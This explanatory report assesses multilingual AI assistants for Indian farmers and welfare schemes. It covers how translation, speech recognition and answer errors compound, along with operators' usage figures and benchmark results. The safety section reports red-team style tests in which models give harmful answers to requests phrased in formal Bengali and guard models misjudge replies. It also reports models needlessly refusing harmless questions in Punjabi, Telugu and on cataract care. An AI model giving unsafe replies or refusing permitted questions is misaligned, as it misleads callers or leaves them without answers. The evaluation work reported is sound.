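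An operator can save the text at every step and find out where a question went wrong, but the caller hears only the final answer. A simple remedy, though it would make calls longer, would be for the assistant to repeat the question before answering it: "You want to know why your instalment has not come. Is that right?" If the assistant produces that sentence by translating the English query back into Hindi, the caller can catch many errors from the first two steps without reading anything.

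Developers can also remove translation steps. The non-profit Digital Green, whose FarmerChat assistant advises farmers and extension workers, was testing a model that would answer in local dialects without translating through English, according to OpenAI's *Digital Green*.

### How the errors add up

Counting retrieval and answer-writing together, the chain has five steps. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

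0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

About 23 calls in 100 would go wrong at some step, although each step looks good by itself. With six steps instead of five, about 74% of calls would be handled correctly. For all five steps to be right in 95% of calls, each would have to be right about 99% of the time.

But errors are probably not independent, because a noisy line or an unfamiliar dialect can cause trouble at several steps in the same call. The share of calls without errors would be 95% if the errors at all five steps fell on the same calls, and 75% if no two errors fell on the same call. The 77% figure, which assumes independence, is close to the bottom of that range, so it may be too low as an average.

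The average can hide a much worse result for some callers. Suppose each step is right 98% of the time for the four in five callers who speak something close to standard Hindi, and 83% of the time for the fifth, who speaks a regional dialect. The average for each step is still 95%. The whole chain works for 80% of calls overall, which is better than the estimate that treats the steps as independent, but it works for 90% of the first group's calls and only 39% of the second group's.

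Some mistakes also do no harm. A language model may interpret a farmer's question correctly even if "instalment" is misspelt, and losing "please" doesn't change the question's meaning. Multiplying the accuracy of each part of the system therefore cannot replace a test that compares spoken questions with spoken answers.

Jugalbandi and Kisan e-Mitra have both used Bhashini's translation technology. A farmer who doubts one chatbot and asks another may be putting his question through the same translation model. If so, matching answers would be only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

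### What the operators publish

Most published figures measure use. Construction World's *Kisan e-Mitra and IoT-Enabled Systems Boost Agricultural Productivity* gives the government's count for Kisan e-Mitra from spring 2025, and Tech Observer gives one from 2026. The figures for Bharat-VISTAAR come from a minister's written answer to parliament in August 2026, which IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026) reports.

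| | Jugalbandi | Kisan e-Mitra | Bharat-VISTAAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 in 2023 | 11, including English | Hindi and English; Telugu agreed in November 2026 |
| Users | None found | Over 290,000 served; over 400,000 enrolled by July 2025 | Over 300,000 served by August 2026 |
| Queries | None found | Over 9.2 million by spring 2025; over 9.5 million in 2026 | Over 7.2 million by August 2026 |
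| "Resolved" grievances | None found | "Over 3 million" and "5 M+" | None found |
| Error rate by language | None found | None found | None found |
| Main sources | Microsoft | Wadhwani AI, Construction World, Tech Observer | IndiAgri, Andhrajyothy |

Even the usage counts for Kisan e-Mitra are hard to reconcile. In spring 2025 the government reported over 20,000 queries a day. The 2026 figure is more than 8,000 a day, but the total number of queries grew by only about 300,000 between the two reports, which are at least eight months apart. At 8,000 a day, that growth would take little more than a month. The ministry may have changed how it counts, or repeated an old total.

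Reported figures for Bharat-VISTAAR's reach differ widely depending on whether they count farmers "connected" or farmers served. NITI Aayog says more than 140 million farmers are "connected", which exceeds its estimate of 110 million landowning farmers in the whole country. About six weeks later, the minister reported just over 300,000 farmers served. The larger figure probably counts the farmers the platform is meant for. Based on the smaller figure, the service recorded an average of 24 queries per farmer in six months, so either a fairly small group uses it heavily or each exchange counts as several queries.

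The World Bank cites MahaVISTAAR's more than 3 million downloads as proof that farmers and frontline staff want fast, reliable advice. The downloads are decent evidence of that demand, but they are no evidence of whether MahaVISTAAR's advice is reliable.

### What "resolved" means

Wadhwani AI credits Kisan e-Mitra with resolving over 3 million grievances for more than 290,000 farmers since February 2024. That is about ten grievances per farmer in a scheme that pays three times a year, so the total may not represent 3 million separate problems put right.

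Another account by Wadhwani AI suggests a more modest meaning. It reports that the chatbot "answered" 2.69 million queries in 186 days, and a footnote defines a query as one interaction, or a series of them, between a user and the chatbot. (The dates in the same footnote, 6 March to 5 August 2024, span 153 days.) The account also reports a 668% increase over manual grievance handling. If the manual figure counts cases that officials dealt with, this percentage compares chatbot conversations with completed cases.

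In its 2023 answer to parliament, the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare listed the official channels for grievances and separately described Kisan e-Mitra as an additional aid for answering queries. So "resolved" most likely means that the chatbot gave a reply. By that definition, a farmer's grievance is resolved when he hears that payments are late across his district. If he calls back twice because the answer made no sense, his calls may be counted as three resolved grievances.

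Some of these replies surely settled the matter. A farmer who learns that his identity check has lapsed, and completes it, no longer needs an official. Kisan e-Mitra's operators are well placed to find out how often this happens, because the chatbot already draws on beneficiary data. Without asking farmers to file reports, they could check how many of those who asked about a stopped payment received the next instalment. This would not prove that the chatbot's advice was the cause, but if the figure were low in one language, the operators would know where to look.

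### Accuracy claims from developers

*Use of AI in Agriculture* (2025), another answer to parliament from the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare, described Kisan e-Mitra without giving any figure for use or accuracy. IndiAgri reported that in August 2026 the minister told parliament the government had made no specific assessment of AI's impact on farming. Internal tests may well exist, but outsiders cannot use them to compare how likely Tamil and Hindi speakers are to get a right answer.

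Developers of related systems have published a few figures. ITU's *VISTAAR*, a slide presentation on an earlier farm assistant with the same name as the national platform, reports the most striking ones. In a 2024 test, the developers added reranking, a step in which GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, sorted the retrieved passages by relevance so that the assistant could answer from the best ones. The share of responses with hallucinations (made-up content) fell from 23% to 0%, and the share with irrelevant information fell from 37% to 3%. Responses came 65% faster but cost six times as much.

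This is good evidence that better retrieval can remove many invented answers. The slide omits the number of responses, so it is unclear how close to zero the true hallucination rate was. If none were found, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10% with 30 responses, or about 1% with 300. The slide also omits the language of the test, who judged the responses and how they defined a hallucination. The judges might have passed an answer taken faithfully from an outdated circular or, if they read the responses in English, one whose meaning was later reversed in translation. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, and a system built today would have different error rates and costs.

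FarmerChat's users were also different. Digital Green first gave it to extension workers instead of farmers so that a person with some training would review the advice, its chief executive told OpenAI. Someone who calls 155261 has no trained person to review the answer.

Verma reports that the accuracy of the state farm chatbot rose from just above 50% to 95% over six months. Agricultural experts had found that it misclassified questions and often ignored the farmer's location, and the team rebuilt both the classification and the location handling. Verma does not describe the test questions or give results by language. If the experts typed their questions, the 95% figure excludes errors in speech recognition and translation, which would also have to work for a farmer to get a correct spoken answer in their own language.

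### The case for deployment

Many of these farmers had no good source of answers before. India has one extension worker for every 650 farmers according to OpenAI, and one for more than 1,000 according to Verma. Wadhwani AI describes backlogs in local offices where officials handled PM-KISAN queries by hand. According to Microsoft, a villager with a question about a scheme may have to queue at a service centre, go home for a missing document and queue again. A day labourer who does this loses a day's pay. Some people go without an answer, and others pay a middleman. Khan hoped the chatbot would spare Biwan's drivers that expense when they applied for licences.

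Users also value independence. Urmila Devi, a farmer in Uttar Pradesh, told the World Bank how she used to handle crop problems: "Earlier, I had to depend on someone else." The World Bank supports such projects and chose whom to quote, so her view may not be typical. But independence is a real benefit that error rates don't measure.

If the chatbot correctly tells the farmer in the constructed case that his identity check has lapsed, he could fix the problem that afternoon with a borrowed smartphone. The ministry's app lets a farmer complete the check at home by scanning his face, and he can use it to help up to 100 neighbours do the same.

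Whether an imperfect chatbot leaves people better off depends on what they would have done without it. Take a chatbot that is right 77% of the time, and suppose that a wrong answer leads a farmer to wait and lose a Rs 2,000 instalment. One farmer would otherwise have gone to the service centre, lost Rs 400 in wages and got the right answer. The chatbot saves him Rs 400 when it is right and costs him Rs 2,000 when it is wrong, so he loses about Rs 150 on average. It would have to be right more than 83% of the time for him to benefit. His neighbour would not have made the trip and would have lost the instalment anyway. She gains Rs 2,000 from a right answer and loses nothing from a wrong one, so she is about Rs 1,540 better off on average.

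These amounts are invented, but the difference between the two farmers is real. Errors alone don't show that a service should close, because the neighbour would lose most if it did, but helping people with no alternative doesn't justify the service for everyone, since an easy phone call also attracts those who would have made the trip. At 95% accuracy, both farmers in the example would gain from the call. The government plans more services of this kind. In August 2026 it announced work on voice-first, multilingual AI for public services generally, according to IANS's *Govt to develop multilingual AI for citizen-centric governance, public service delivery* (2026). In October the Ministry of Cooperation was encouraging farmers to ring Bharati, as Indian Cooperative's *'Bharati AI' Offers One-Call Farm Advice* (2026) reported.

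## Safety tests: harmful answers and refusals in Indian languages

The operators of Indian welfare assistants publish little about how their services perform in each language, so most evidence on safety comes from researchers who test general-purpose language models. These researchers look for two opposite failures. One is unsafe content, such as a reply that garlic can cure cancer. The other is needless refusal. In an invented example, a student asks which scholarships are open to Scheduled Castes, an official category for castes that have long suffered discrimination, and the model declines to answer because it treats any question about caste as dangerous.

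A student can notice a refusal more easily than a wrong answer, because she knows that she got no list. She may still miss out on the scholarship because of it. She can ask again in English if she knows it, but a vernacular-language user may have no second language to try and could take the refusal to mean that she is not eligible.

### How the tests work

Researchers write a set of prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and translators put each one into several languages. The researchers then give every version to each model. There are usually too many answers for people to read, so another model, called the judge, labels each one, and people check a sample. The researchers then compare the labels across languages. If a model declines a harmful request in Hindi but complies in Odia, its safety training has not carried over to Odia.

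*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) applied this design to Hindi, Bengali, Odia, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Gujarati, Punjabi, Nepali and Urdu. Native speakers translated 500 English prompts into all twelve languages, producing 6,000 test prompts. Of the English prompts, 330 are harmful, on subjects such as caste, religion, politics and false health claims. Another 125 are harmless, such as a question about the capital of Kerala, and 45 are deliberately ambiguous. Reviewers checked 720 of the translations and replaced 28. If the rest were of the same quality, about 200 faulty translations remained in the test.

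Ten models answered every prompt, producing 60,000 answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, labelled 50.5% of them safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous. The last column of the table gives each model's consistency score across languages. The researchers do not give the formula, but the score is probably the average share of a prompt's translations that received the prompt's most common label.

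| Model | Safe (%) | Unsafe (%) | Refusal (%) | Ambiguous (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 3.0 | 84.8 |
| Llama 4 | 78.7 | 5.3 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 79.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 2.6 | 27.1 | 10.0 | 77.1 |
| Command A | 59.2 | 12.9 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5 | 20.7 | 16.1 | 4.7 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 56.9 | 7.6 | 22.1 | 13.4 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 56.4 | 8.7 | 22.7 | 12.2 | 66.6 |
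| Command R | 33.8 | 33.5 | 11.2 | 21.5 | 58.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.9 | 45.5 | 35.3 | 6.4 | 58.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 4.6 | 49.5 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 63.8 |

The overall figures depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 7B, both small, gave half of the unsafe answers. Without them, the unsafe share falls from 18.7% to 11.5%. The models were also old by the time the test came out in March 2026. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025, and the Mistral model dates from December 2023.

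The judge's instructions also defined "unsafe" broadly, to cover factually wrong answers as well as harmful ones. Only 4.6% of Qwen's answers counted as safe, although a quarter of the prompts were harmless. Even if all its safe answers were to harmless prompts, it failed on at least four in five of those. A model that fails on questions like the one about Kerala's capital probably has trouble with the languages themselves, which is a capability failure rather than a lapse in its safety training.

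Safe answers were more common in Hindi and Marathi than in most of the other languages, while refusals and ambiguous answers were more common in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. The test itself may explain some of that gap. The researchers capped each answer at 200 tokens (word fragments), and many models need more tokens for Odia or Kannada than for English. In one published sample, the judge, GPT-4o, labelled a Kannada answer ambiguous because it was incomplete. GPT-4o was also a somewhat less reliable judge in these languages. When bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 of the answers, their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.69 in Hindi but 0.61 in Odia and 0.60 in Punjabi, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

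The test gives clearer evidence of needless refusals, because a model has no good reason to decline a harmless question. Mistral 7B refused 77 of the 125 harmless prompts in Punjabi. Even Llama 4, which had the second-highest share of safe answers overall, refused 29 of the 125 in Telugu. Models did not always refuse less often in better-resourced languages. Qwen refused a third of the harmless prompts in Hindi, more than in Bengali, Marathi or Gujarati.

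### What 12.8% agreement means

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that a model's answers got the same label in all twelve languages for only 12.8% of prompts. They conclude that identical prompts produce different safety judgments in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes. That makes it sound as if switching from Hindi to Tamil would nearly always change the result, which is wrong, since one odd label among twelve is enough to break the agreement. Suppose each translation has an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, independently of the others. The chance that all twelve get it is

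0.84^12 ≈ 0.12

With three languages instead of twelve, the same model would show full agreement on about 59% of prompts.

Mistakes by the judge, GPT-4o, also lower the figure. In a sample of 400 answers, the researchers found that it had labelled 33 unsafe answers as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe, an error rate of 12%. If these errors were random, a model that behaved identically in every language would still show full agreement on only about 22% of prompts. The judge probably makes the same mistake on several translations of a difficult prompt, so the true effect should be smaller.

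The labels also overlap, because an appropriate refusal can count as safe but refusals have their own label. In the published samples, an answer that discouraged arson was labelled safe, while one that declined to teach shoplifting was labelled a refusal. Two equally good refusals in Hindi and Tamil could therefore be counted as a disagreement.

According to the paper's introduction, over 45% of harmful prompts received inconsistent labels across languages. This could be compatible with the 12.8% agreement, because that figure covers all prompts and requires twelve identical labels. But the researchers do not explain where the 45% comes from, and it does not match their results for harmful prompts. Of the prompts labelled harmful in English, 63.3% kept a harmful label in most languages and 36.7% did not.

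Agreement between different models answering in the same language is a closer match. A majority of models agreed on 54.4% of harmful prompts, leaving 45.6% without majority agreement. The introduction may therefore have presented disagreement between models as disagreement between languages. The 63.3% figure and the consistency scores in the table better measure the effect of changing the language. They still show a problem, since even Grok-3, the most consistent model, scored 84.8%.

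### Writing style in Bengali

Translating English prompts can miss harms specific to a place. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) built BanglaSafe, a test based on Bangladeshi law, court cases and news reports. It covers 17 kinds of harm, including dowry violence, fake doctors and fraud on bKash, a mobile payment service. The researchers searched 80,587 prompts from twelve English safety datasets for 20 such local terms and found a single match, the word "dowry".

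Of the 879 prompts that the abstract describes as Bengali, 338 are in English, for comparison. The researchers put the same harmful requests to 18 models in direct English, formal newspaper Bengali, casual Bengali mixed with English, and official styles in both languages. The models gave at least partly unsafe answers to 63.3% of the formal Bengali prompts, 50.4% of the direct English ones and 45.8% of the casual Bengali ones. Writing style within Bengali thus made a bigger difference than switching from English to Bengali.

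Most of the extra failures in formal Bengali were "partial" answers, which described in general terms how a harm works without giving usable instructions. Strictly harmful answers were less common in formal Bengali (13.5%) than in direct English (18.7%), and least common in casual Bengali (7.7%). The two labels are hard to tell apart. When two native speakers labelled 300 answers using the test's four categories, their agreement was only 0.286, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

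The formal prompts read like newspaper reports, while the casual ones asked for help as a friend might or described a personal emergency. The 17-point gap therefore reflects the apparent purpose of the request as well as its vocabulary and grammar. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 570 of the prompts and judged the answers, but a second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a similar overall result (50.0% unsafe or partly unsafe, against Claude's 53.6%).

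This is mildly reassuring for low-literacy users, who are unlikely to speak like a newspaper, because the style closest to everyday speech produced the fewest unsafe answers. However, the casual prompts imitate how young Bangladeshis text, which is not how an older farmer talks. The test also doesn't include speech, and without a set of harmless questions it can't show whether a model did well in casual Bengali partly by refusing too much.

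### Guard models

Operators can add a guard model, which labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe so that the service can block the unsafe ones. The BanglaSafe abstract reports that even leading models fail on nearly half of all cases when they evaluate Bengali content, but the detailed results vary widely between models. Islam and colleagues measured how well two guard models agreed with their judge. Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an agreement score of 0.014, barely above chance, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.667. The rates at which the two models labelled answers unsafe imply that Llama Guard 4 disagreed with the judge on about half of the answers and gpt-oss-safeguard on about one in six.

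The researchers attribute the difference mainly to what each guard model counts as unsafe. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.4% of answers, close to the share that the judge considered strictly harmful, whereas OpenAI's model also flagged many partial answers. But this cannot fully explain the difference, because the answers Llama Guard 4 flagged were hardly more likely than the others to be unsafe by the judge's standard. If it had flagged only answers that the judge also considered unsafe, its agreement with the judge would have been about 0.27.

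It evidently recognised most harmful requests in Bengali but did much worse at judging the replies, and this problem does not seem specific to Bengali. When it saw only the prompts, it flagged 96.6% of the formal Bengali ones, 88.9% of the casual Bengali ones and 92.5% of the direct English ones. It flagged only 22.4%, 20.1% and 18.9% of the respective answers.

One attempted remedy is to train a guard model on Indian languages. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) adapted a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, using about 25,000 training examples in each of ten Indian languages and English. They measured it by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a guard model misses unsafe text or flags safe text. It averaged 0.880 on users' prompts and 0.885 on models' answers across the eleven languages. The average for the Indian languages was only about 0.01 below the English score.

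This is a good result for a model that small, and the model beat CultureGuard, an earlier multilingual guard model, by an average of about 0.056. It was weaker on harms specific to Indian culture, where it scored 0.825 on answers, and on languages missing from its training, such as Konkani, where its score on users' prompts fell to 0.753. The small gap with English may also make the model look better than it would be in real use. The researchers produced most of the data with Google Translate, so the model was both trained and tested on machine-translated text in languages such as Hindi and Telugu. A villager's spoken question in dialect, transcribed with errors, looks quite different from that text.

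Bramhecha and colleagues also report that IndicGuard wrongly refused none of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an English set that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Their figures suggest a mistake, because the reported accuracies of 100% on harmless prompts, 58.57% on unsafe ones and 58.67% overall are possible only if nearly every prompt counted as unsafe. XSTest has 450 prompts, and the percentages fit 449 unsafe prompts and one harmless one.

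The standard version has 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe ones. If the researchers used that version with the wrong labels, the guard model refused 263 prompts in total, at least 63 of them harmless, so its needless refusal rate would be at least 25%, not zero.

Needless refusals are a particular problem for people who don't speak a standard form of their language. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) presents a guard model for six forms of Bengali, including dialects, misspelt text and Bengali in Roman letters. The model's main remaining problem was that it blocked too many harmless prompts that were in dialect or contained errors. A low-literacy user's question is likely to have these features once speech recognition has turned it into text.

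Labelling offensive prompts separately from harmful ones can help with this. *BanglaShield* (2026), another Bengali safety test, does so, and under its judging rule a prompt that is only offensive should normally get a useful answer. By that rule, a guard model should not block a farmer who swears at the agriculture office while asking where his money is.

### Government tests and newer models

Public bodies have also begun to run multilingual tests. Singapore's AI safety institute led one with institutes and government offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first described it in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026)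 gives the full account. The test covered two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and ten languages, including one Indian language, Telugu.

People and a judge model both labelled the answers, and the human label counted where they differed. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but the gap was never more than about 10 to 15 percentage points. Their safeguards were weakest against deliberate attempts to defeat them, especially outside English.

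In the Telugu tests, a model could score reasonably well on safety without being useful. Many answers were labelled "harmless" only because they had nothing to do with the question. More than three quarters of one model's replies to Telugu prompts were in English, which would not help a person who cannot read English. The models also refused some questions that they had misread. When asked about a student at Bunkyo High School in Japan, one model garbled the student's name, turned the school into "Bank High School" and replied that it had no access to private information about individuals.

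Canada's institute, which contributed the Telugu analysis, thought the safest reply to most of the prompts would have been to admit not understanding the language, but noted that the models almost never did so. The judge and the human annotator disagreed on 15% of the Telugu answers, the second-highest rate of the ten languages. There was only one annotator, so nobody independently checked the human labels.

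The two models are well out of date, and newer ones do better in the largest Indian languages. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model gave harmless answers to 97.84% of harmful requests and refused only 0.06% of harmless ones. Results on harmful requests differed little among seven languages, of which Hindi was the only Indian one. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) also reports that needless refusals were rare, but that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

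These newer models should also misread fewer questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 99.4% of its English result in Hindi and 99.2% in Bengali on a general knowledge test. The test measures capability, not safety, but these scores make garbled answers like those in the Telugu test less likely in Hindi and Bengali. Operators of free public services may still choose smaller or older models to save money, and those models' results could be closer to those in the lower half of the IndicSafe table.

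More such results may follow. The New Delhi Frontier Model Voluntary Commitments, which are not binding and came out of the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, call for developers to evaluate their models in multiple languages, according to Tech Policy Press' *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all*.

### Wrong answers that look harmless

Most of the harmful prompts in these tests imitate a user who wants to spread a rumour, hurt someone or commit fraud, and the model passes by declining. A farmer who asks why his instalment has not come has no such intent. If the assistant tells him that payments are late across his district, the answer is polite and contains nothing illegal or offensive. Even if it is false, it is not the kind of answer that a guard model trained on violence, hate speech and self-harm is meant to block.

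IndicSafe's judge, GPT-4o, could in theory label the answer unsafe, because its instructions cover factual errors. But it received only the prompt and the answer, so without the farmer's payment record it could not have detected that his identity check had lapsed. BanglaSafe would miss the problem because it has no harmless questions. IndicSafe's 45 prompts on false health claims come closest to an ordinary user's situation, but even there the label describes only the text and doesn't measure whether anyone would believe it.

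How much this matters depends on what people ask. In an invented example, a welfare line tak 10,000 questions, ten of which are requests for something harmful. If the assistant mishandles a fifth of those requests and 15% of the rest, it gives two unsafe answers and about 1,500 wrong answers to people who asked in good faith. Halving the first failure rate would prevent one bad answer, while halving the second would prevent about 750. One dangerous answer about a medicine dose could do more harm than many wrong payment dates, so deciding which to fix first also requires weighing how serious the errors are. But a developer who reports only the first rate leaves out nearly all the errors these callers would meet.

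Safety labels also don't capture tone, which can affect whether a listener checks the answer. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) discusses research Anthropic published in July 2026 on how Claude's behaviour varies by language. Claude tended to be warm and reassuring in Hindi, but more rigorous and more likely to challenge the user's assumptions in English. The farmer might hear in Hindi that he need not worry, while an English speaker with the same problem is asked whether he has completed his identity check. A judge would probably label both replies safe, but only the English speaker would have been prompted to look for the cause.

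## Accuracy tests: facts, translation and speech

Testers need to know the correct answers to count wrong ones like the one about late payments. A large hospital in urban India has supplied correct answers to questions about cataract surgery. From December 2023 to June 2024, its patients and the relatives who came with them sent questions to a WhatsApp chatbot by voice or text. GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, drafted each answer from the hospital's documents, and doctors approved or corrected it.

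*HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (Gumma, Raghunath and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models on 749 of these questions, giving each model the same passages from the hospital's documents. GPT-4o compared each answer with the doctor-approved one and scored the model's factual correctness as 0, 1 or 2. The table gives the average scores for six of the models.

| Model | English (666 questions) | Hindi (19) | Kannada (23) | Telugu (14) |
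|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.62 | 1.21 | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| GPT-4 | 1.56 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 1.43 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Mistral Large | 1.42 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| Open Aditi, tuned for Hindi | 1.37 | 0.47 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 scored nearly a fifth lower in the Indian languages than in English. The gap varied widely between models. Gemma 2 was mediocre in every language, while Phi-3.5 did well in English and very poorly in Kannada. Open Aditi, which its developers had adapted for Hindi, still did far better in English. An operator therefore can't choose a model by its English score or by a label marking it as made for Indian languages.

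These numbers are rough. Only 83 questions were not in English, and the paper prints the Kannada scores a second time in place of the Tamil ones. Moving three Hindi answers from the bottom mark to the top would have closed GPT-4's gap between Hindi and English. The Hindi questions were not translations of the English ones, so they may have been harder. The researchers kept only questions for which the doctors had approved GPT-4's draft unchanged, which removed the questions GPT-4 had got wrong. All these models are out of date.

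Some models misunderstood a single word in a question. One person asked, "In how many days can a patient take Karwat?", using a Hindi word for turning over in bed. One model replied that the patient could start cooking after a week, and another advised care when children came near. Another person, asking about shaving, typed "saving", and a model answered that the patient should "not be saved for more than 15 days". A patient would probably notice that these replies made no sense.

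Other errors are harder to catch. Asked whether a patient could eat chapati and puri (two kinds of bread) on the day of surgery, some models said yes and others said no, and either answer sounds sensible. Some models approved a heart medicine that the hospital's documents did not mention, although the doctors had endorsed "I do not know" as the answer. Around half the models refused to answer questions about going back to one's "native place", the usual Indian English term for a home village. One such question was what a patient should do if a problem arose after he got there.

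### How far automated judges agree with people

Gumma and colleagues checked their automated judge on one measure, whether an answer meant the same as the doctors' answer. Native speakers marked five models' answers to 100 English questions and all the Indian-language questions, again from 0 to 2. On average, the judge and the human marker agreed more than 70% of the time. This is moderate agreement, since two markers would agree by chance about a third of the time if all three marks were equally common. The judge ranked the five models in the same order as the native speakers did in every language except Telugu.

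A judge can rank models correctly and still misstate how good their answers are. Human markers scored Mistral Large about the same in English (1.28) and Telugu (1.31), while the judge's marks fell from 1.14 to 0.77. This could be chance, because there were so few Telugu questions and only one person marked each answer, but it is a reason to suspect that part of the gap in the table above comes from the judge. Part of the gap is certainly real, since Phi-3.5's human marks also fell, from 1.30 in English to 0.17 in Kannada. Nobody checked the judge's marks on factual correctness, which the doctors considered the most important measure.

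The safety tests show a similar pattern. IndicSafe's judge agreed with people less in Odia and Punjabi than in Hindi. Even in English, judges match people's average marks better than their marks for single answers. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five farm-advice services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. For the paper, agronomists and an automated judge marked models' answers to 114 English questions. The judge's average marks were close to the agronomists' and sometimes slightly lower, but its marks for individual answers correlated only weakly to moderately with theirs.

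This is good enough for choosing between a strong model and a weak one, but an operator can't use it to work out how many Telugu speakers heard a wrong answer last month. It also can't replace an expert in judging whether a particular answer was wrong.

### Facts and false premises

Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test, *BHRAM-IL*, with 36,047 questions in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English. They ran 10,265 of them on 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Although the paper's title refers to "hallucination recognition", most of the questions test whether a model gives the right answer, not whether it can spot a false one. They cover facts, mathematics, reasoning and language exercises such as putting jumbled words in order. Nearly all of them appear in all five languages, so a lower score in Odia can't be due to harder questions, though it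 could be due to bad translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the questions, and people reviewed only about 10% of the translations.

The best model, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 0.44 out of 1. The lost marks include more than invented answers, because in most categories an answer had to match the reference exactly, and a correct answer in the wrong language normally failed. When the researchers allowed for small differences in wording and for answers in another language, the score rose to 0.61. The model replied in the wrong language 29% of the time, which matters a good deal to a caller who knows only Odia.

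One category does test recognition, using questions with a false premise, such as "Who is the Prime Minister of Gujarat?" (Indian states have chief ministers). The average score was 0.57 in English and about 0.38 in the Indian languages. In an invented example, a fraudster tells a farmer that he must pay a fee to release his instalment, and the farmer asks an assistant where to pay it. If the assistant misses the false premise, it may help him find somewhere to pay. He would have little reason to doubt the reply, because it agrees with what he already believes.

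Terdalkar and colleagues also compared instructions written in English with instructions in the language of the question. Matching the question's language made most models less likely to reply in the wrong language, but no model's score improved, and most fell. On Odia questions with false premises, the average score fell from 0.37 to 0.27. *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (2025) recommends keeping instructions in English. An operator may therefore get better answers by writing its instructions in English, even if none of the service's users speak English.

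### Speech recognition by language

These questions reached the models as text. A caller's question has to get through a speech recogniser first, and researchers measure how well it does so by word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N × 100

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number of words the person said.

Suppose a farmer asks in Hindi, "Mushroom ke liye kaun si dawa daalein?" ("Which treatment should I apply for mushrooms?"). The speech recogniser mistakes "mushroom" for "machchharon", the word for mosquitoes, an error that Collis and colleagues saw in practice. One word in seven is wrong, a word error rate of 14%. The assistant then recommends a mosquito insecticide, which the farmer may spray on mushrooms that people will eat.

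*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 speech recognisers on unscripted telephone conversations from 36,691 people. It accepted any valid spelling of a word, so its error rates should be lower than a strict count would give. The table shows the lowest error rate any system achieved in each language, and the rate for IndicConformer, an open system from AI4Bharat that an operator could run itself.

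| Language | Best system (%) | IndicConformer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| Bengali | 6.1 | 10.7 |
| Urdu | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| Marathi | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Punjabi | 11.2 | 14.9 |
| Assamese | 12.7 | 14.3 |
| Gujarati | 12.8 | 18.0 |
| Odia | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| Tamil | 14.2 | 19.9 |
| Kannada | 16.3 | 21.4 |
| Chhattisgarhi | 17.2 | 31.6 |
| Telugu | 18.2 | 23.7 |
| Bhojpuri | 18.4 | 35.4 |
| Malayalam | 18.9 | 26.0 |
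| Maithili | 24.7 | 24.7 |

If errors struck words independently, the best system would get at least one word wrong in about 30% of seven-word questions in Hindi and about 76% in Bhojpuri. Real errors cluster, and many are harmless, so these figures overstate the damage. But the choice of system matters as much as the language. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini Transcribe scored 19.6% in Hindi and 295.9% in Gujarati, nearly three errors for every word spoken. (The rate can pass 100% because added words count.)

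A language's average error rate also hides higher rates among people whose speech is furthest from its standard form. District averages ranged from about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to 44% in one part of Kerala. Error rates were 55% to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 13.4% on the clearest quarter of recordings and 23.4% on the worst quarter.

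Amazon's recogniser also made more errors on very short utterances, getting 18.7% of words wrong when people spoke for less than two seconds, compared with 10.5% when they spoke for more than five. This weakens the remedy of reading a question back to the caller and asking "Is that right?", because the answer is likely to be one word. Letting the caller press a key instead would avoid the problem.

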